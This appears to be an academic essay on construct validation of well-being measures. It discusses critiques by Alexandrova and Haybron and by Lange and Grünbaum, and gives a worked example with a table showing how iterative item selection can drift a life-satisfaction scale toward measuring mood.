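Researchers who study well-being already claim to adjust their measures to everything they know. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, reconstruct this reasoning as three conditions. A plausible theory of the property should inspire the measure, people's pattern of answers should indicate that the measure tracks the property, and the scores should vary in the way researchers expect from what else they know. Alexandrova and Haybron defend this approach in principle and compare it to Chang's account of temperature, but they object to how researchers apply it.

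The third condition is too easy to meet. When Diener and colleagues introduced the Satisfaction with Life Scale, part of their evidence came from 53 elderly people in Illinois. The participants' scores correlated at 0.43 with interviewers' ratings of how active they remained and how inclined they were towards self-directed learning. That correlation is adequate by the field's standards, but an active person can still think their life has gone badly.

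Almost everything seems to correlate with well-being, so two measures can both look plausible but imply different things about what matters. In a global survey, people's evaluations of their lives were more closely related to material prosperity, while their recent feelings were more closely related to whether they had friends to count on, were treated with respect or had learned something new. Some researchers prefer life evaluations because these respond more to income and good government. Alexandrova and Haybron ask why a better measure should respond more to them. If well-being consists in pleasant experience, as hedonists believe, a weak relation to income might be a discovery about well-being rather than a fault in the measure.

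They also criticise the Positive and Negative Affect Scale, a 20-item mood questionnaire. Its items include attentive, alert and strong, but not joy, sadness, anxiety or peace of mind. Its designers started with a long list of English mood words and used factor analysis to remove those that added little statistically. This is a sensible way to shorten a list, but it can't identify the feelings that matter most to a person's life.

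Alexandrova and Haybron propose that researchers also assess normative validity, or how well a measure reflects what is important about the property. They admit that they haven't documented how common the problem is. Their comparison of the two measures concerns well-being as a whole, so it doesn't show that a life satisfaction scale fails to measure life satisfaction. But they are right that correlations can't determine which measure a government should use to judge its citizens' well-being.

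Alexandrova argued in a 2017 book that construct validation can justify confidence in well-being scales. Lange and Grünbaum reply that it does so only for people who let data change their theory of what well-being is, and they question whether even an ideal version of the process could convince a sceptic.

They imagine two theories of students' well-being, each with its own scale. The first theory defines well-being as developing one's abilities, and its scale includes questions about self-discovery. The second defines it as having more pleasant than unpleasant experiences. Suppose the second scale correlates with income and social life, as its theory predicts, but the first doesn't correlate with emotional health, as its theory predicts it should. By the logic of validation, these results support the second theory.

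Many moral philosophers would reject that inference because they think careful argument, not survey data, should determine what makes a life go well. Lange and Grünbaum call this view methodological non-naturalism. Someone who holds it and is convinced that well-being consists in developing one's abilities will say that the second scale measures something else, however well it correlates.

Lange and Grünbaum argue convincingly that such a philosopher can't still accept validation while following Duhem and blaming the scale for every failed prediction, because validation raises confidence in a theory only if a failed prediction could have counted against it.

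Citing the success of thermometry doesn't answer the sceptic either. In *Well-Being Coherentism*, Hersch recommends adjusting theories and measures together for the sake of scientific progress. The non-naturalist can reply that this method suits temperature but not a question about value, and Lange and Grünbaum conclude that appealing to epistemic iteration assumes what the sceptic denies.

Their conclusion still allows a non-naturalist who is a hedonist to use validation to test whether a scale measures pleasure. The psychologist can do the same for life satisfaction, because she defined it as a person's own judgement of how their life is going. How people judge their lives is an empirical matter, even if philosophers disagree about whether those judgements make up well-being.

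### Agreeing on the wrong property

The main objection to epistemic iteration is that, even when everyone accepts the definition, a measure and a theory could correct each other until both describe a rival property.

Suppose the psychologist writes six new items. Two depend mainly on satisfaction (with strengths of 0.7 and 0.6) and less on mood (0.3 each). The other four depend mainly on mood (0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8) and less on satisfaction (0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2). Satisfaction and mood are independent, and she doesn't know any of these strengths. In each round, she drops the item that correlates least with the sum of the others.

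| Version | Average correlation among items | Correlation of total with satisfaction | Correlation of total with mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six items | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Five items | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Four items | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

Both items about satisfaction disappear, and the remaining items agree with each other better than before. She then notices that scores change more from day to day than she expected, so she revises her theory to say that life satisfaction fluctuates daily. The revised theory predicts the new scores better, because the theory and the scores now both describe mood.

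A series of small revisions can move a measure a long way from its target even if each one follows the principle of respect, which requires a new version to agree with the one before. The four-item total, for example, still correlates at 0.95 with the six-item total, so it satisfies the principle.

Isaac offers a stronger reply, based on agreement between methods that rest on different assumptions. In the early twentieth century, physicists used several methods to estimate Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin studied the random jostling of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with oil drops, in an experiment where the same jostling was only a source of noise. They reached similar values for the constant, and Isaac argues that this would have been very unlikely unless there were a stable quantity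 to find.

Isaac adds that the theoretical description of that quantity could still be revised. If very different measures of life satisfaction agreed closely, the psychologist would have good evidence of something stable, but she could still have misnamed it. Isaac's argument also concerns precise numerical measurement, which questionnaires may not provide.

In Chang's view, abstract quantities such as absolute temperature have no definite values until researchers connect them to real procedures. He would therefore reject the idea that progress means getting closer to a true value that existed all along. Thomson's work gives this view some support. In 1848, he had proposed a different absolute scale, on which 200 degrees by the air thermometer was about 180. Both absolute scales are independent of any substance and put objects in the same order, so choosing between them was partly a matter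 of convenience.

Life satisfaction and mood, however, are different properties, not two scales for the same one. They rank people differently, and a person can be high on one and low on the other. The psychologist would be wrong to confuse them even if her revised theory and questionnaire agreed perfectly.

To notice the mistake, she needs evidence that her revisions can't change. She could repeat the same experiments after each revision, as in a calibration experiment. If a film raised mood by half a standard deviation, the six-item total would rise by 0.38 standard deviations, so she could notice the problem before dropping any items. If new homes raised satisfaction by half a standard deviation without changing mood, the six-item total would rise by 0.27 standard deviations, but the four-item total would rise by only 0.17.
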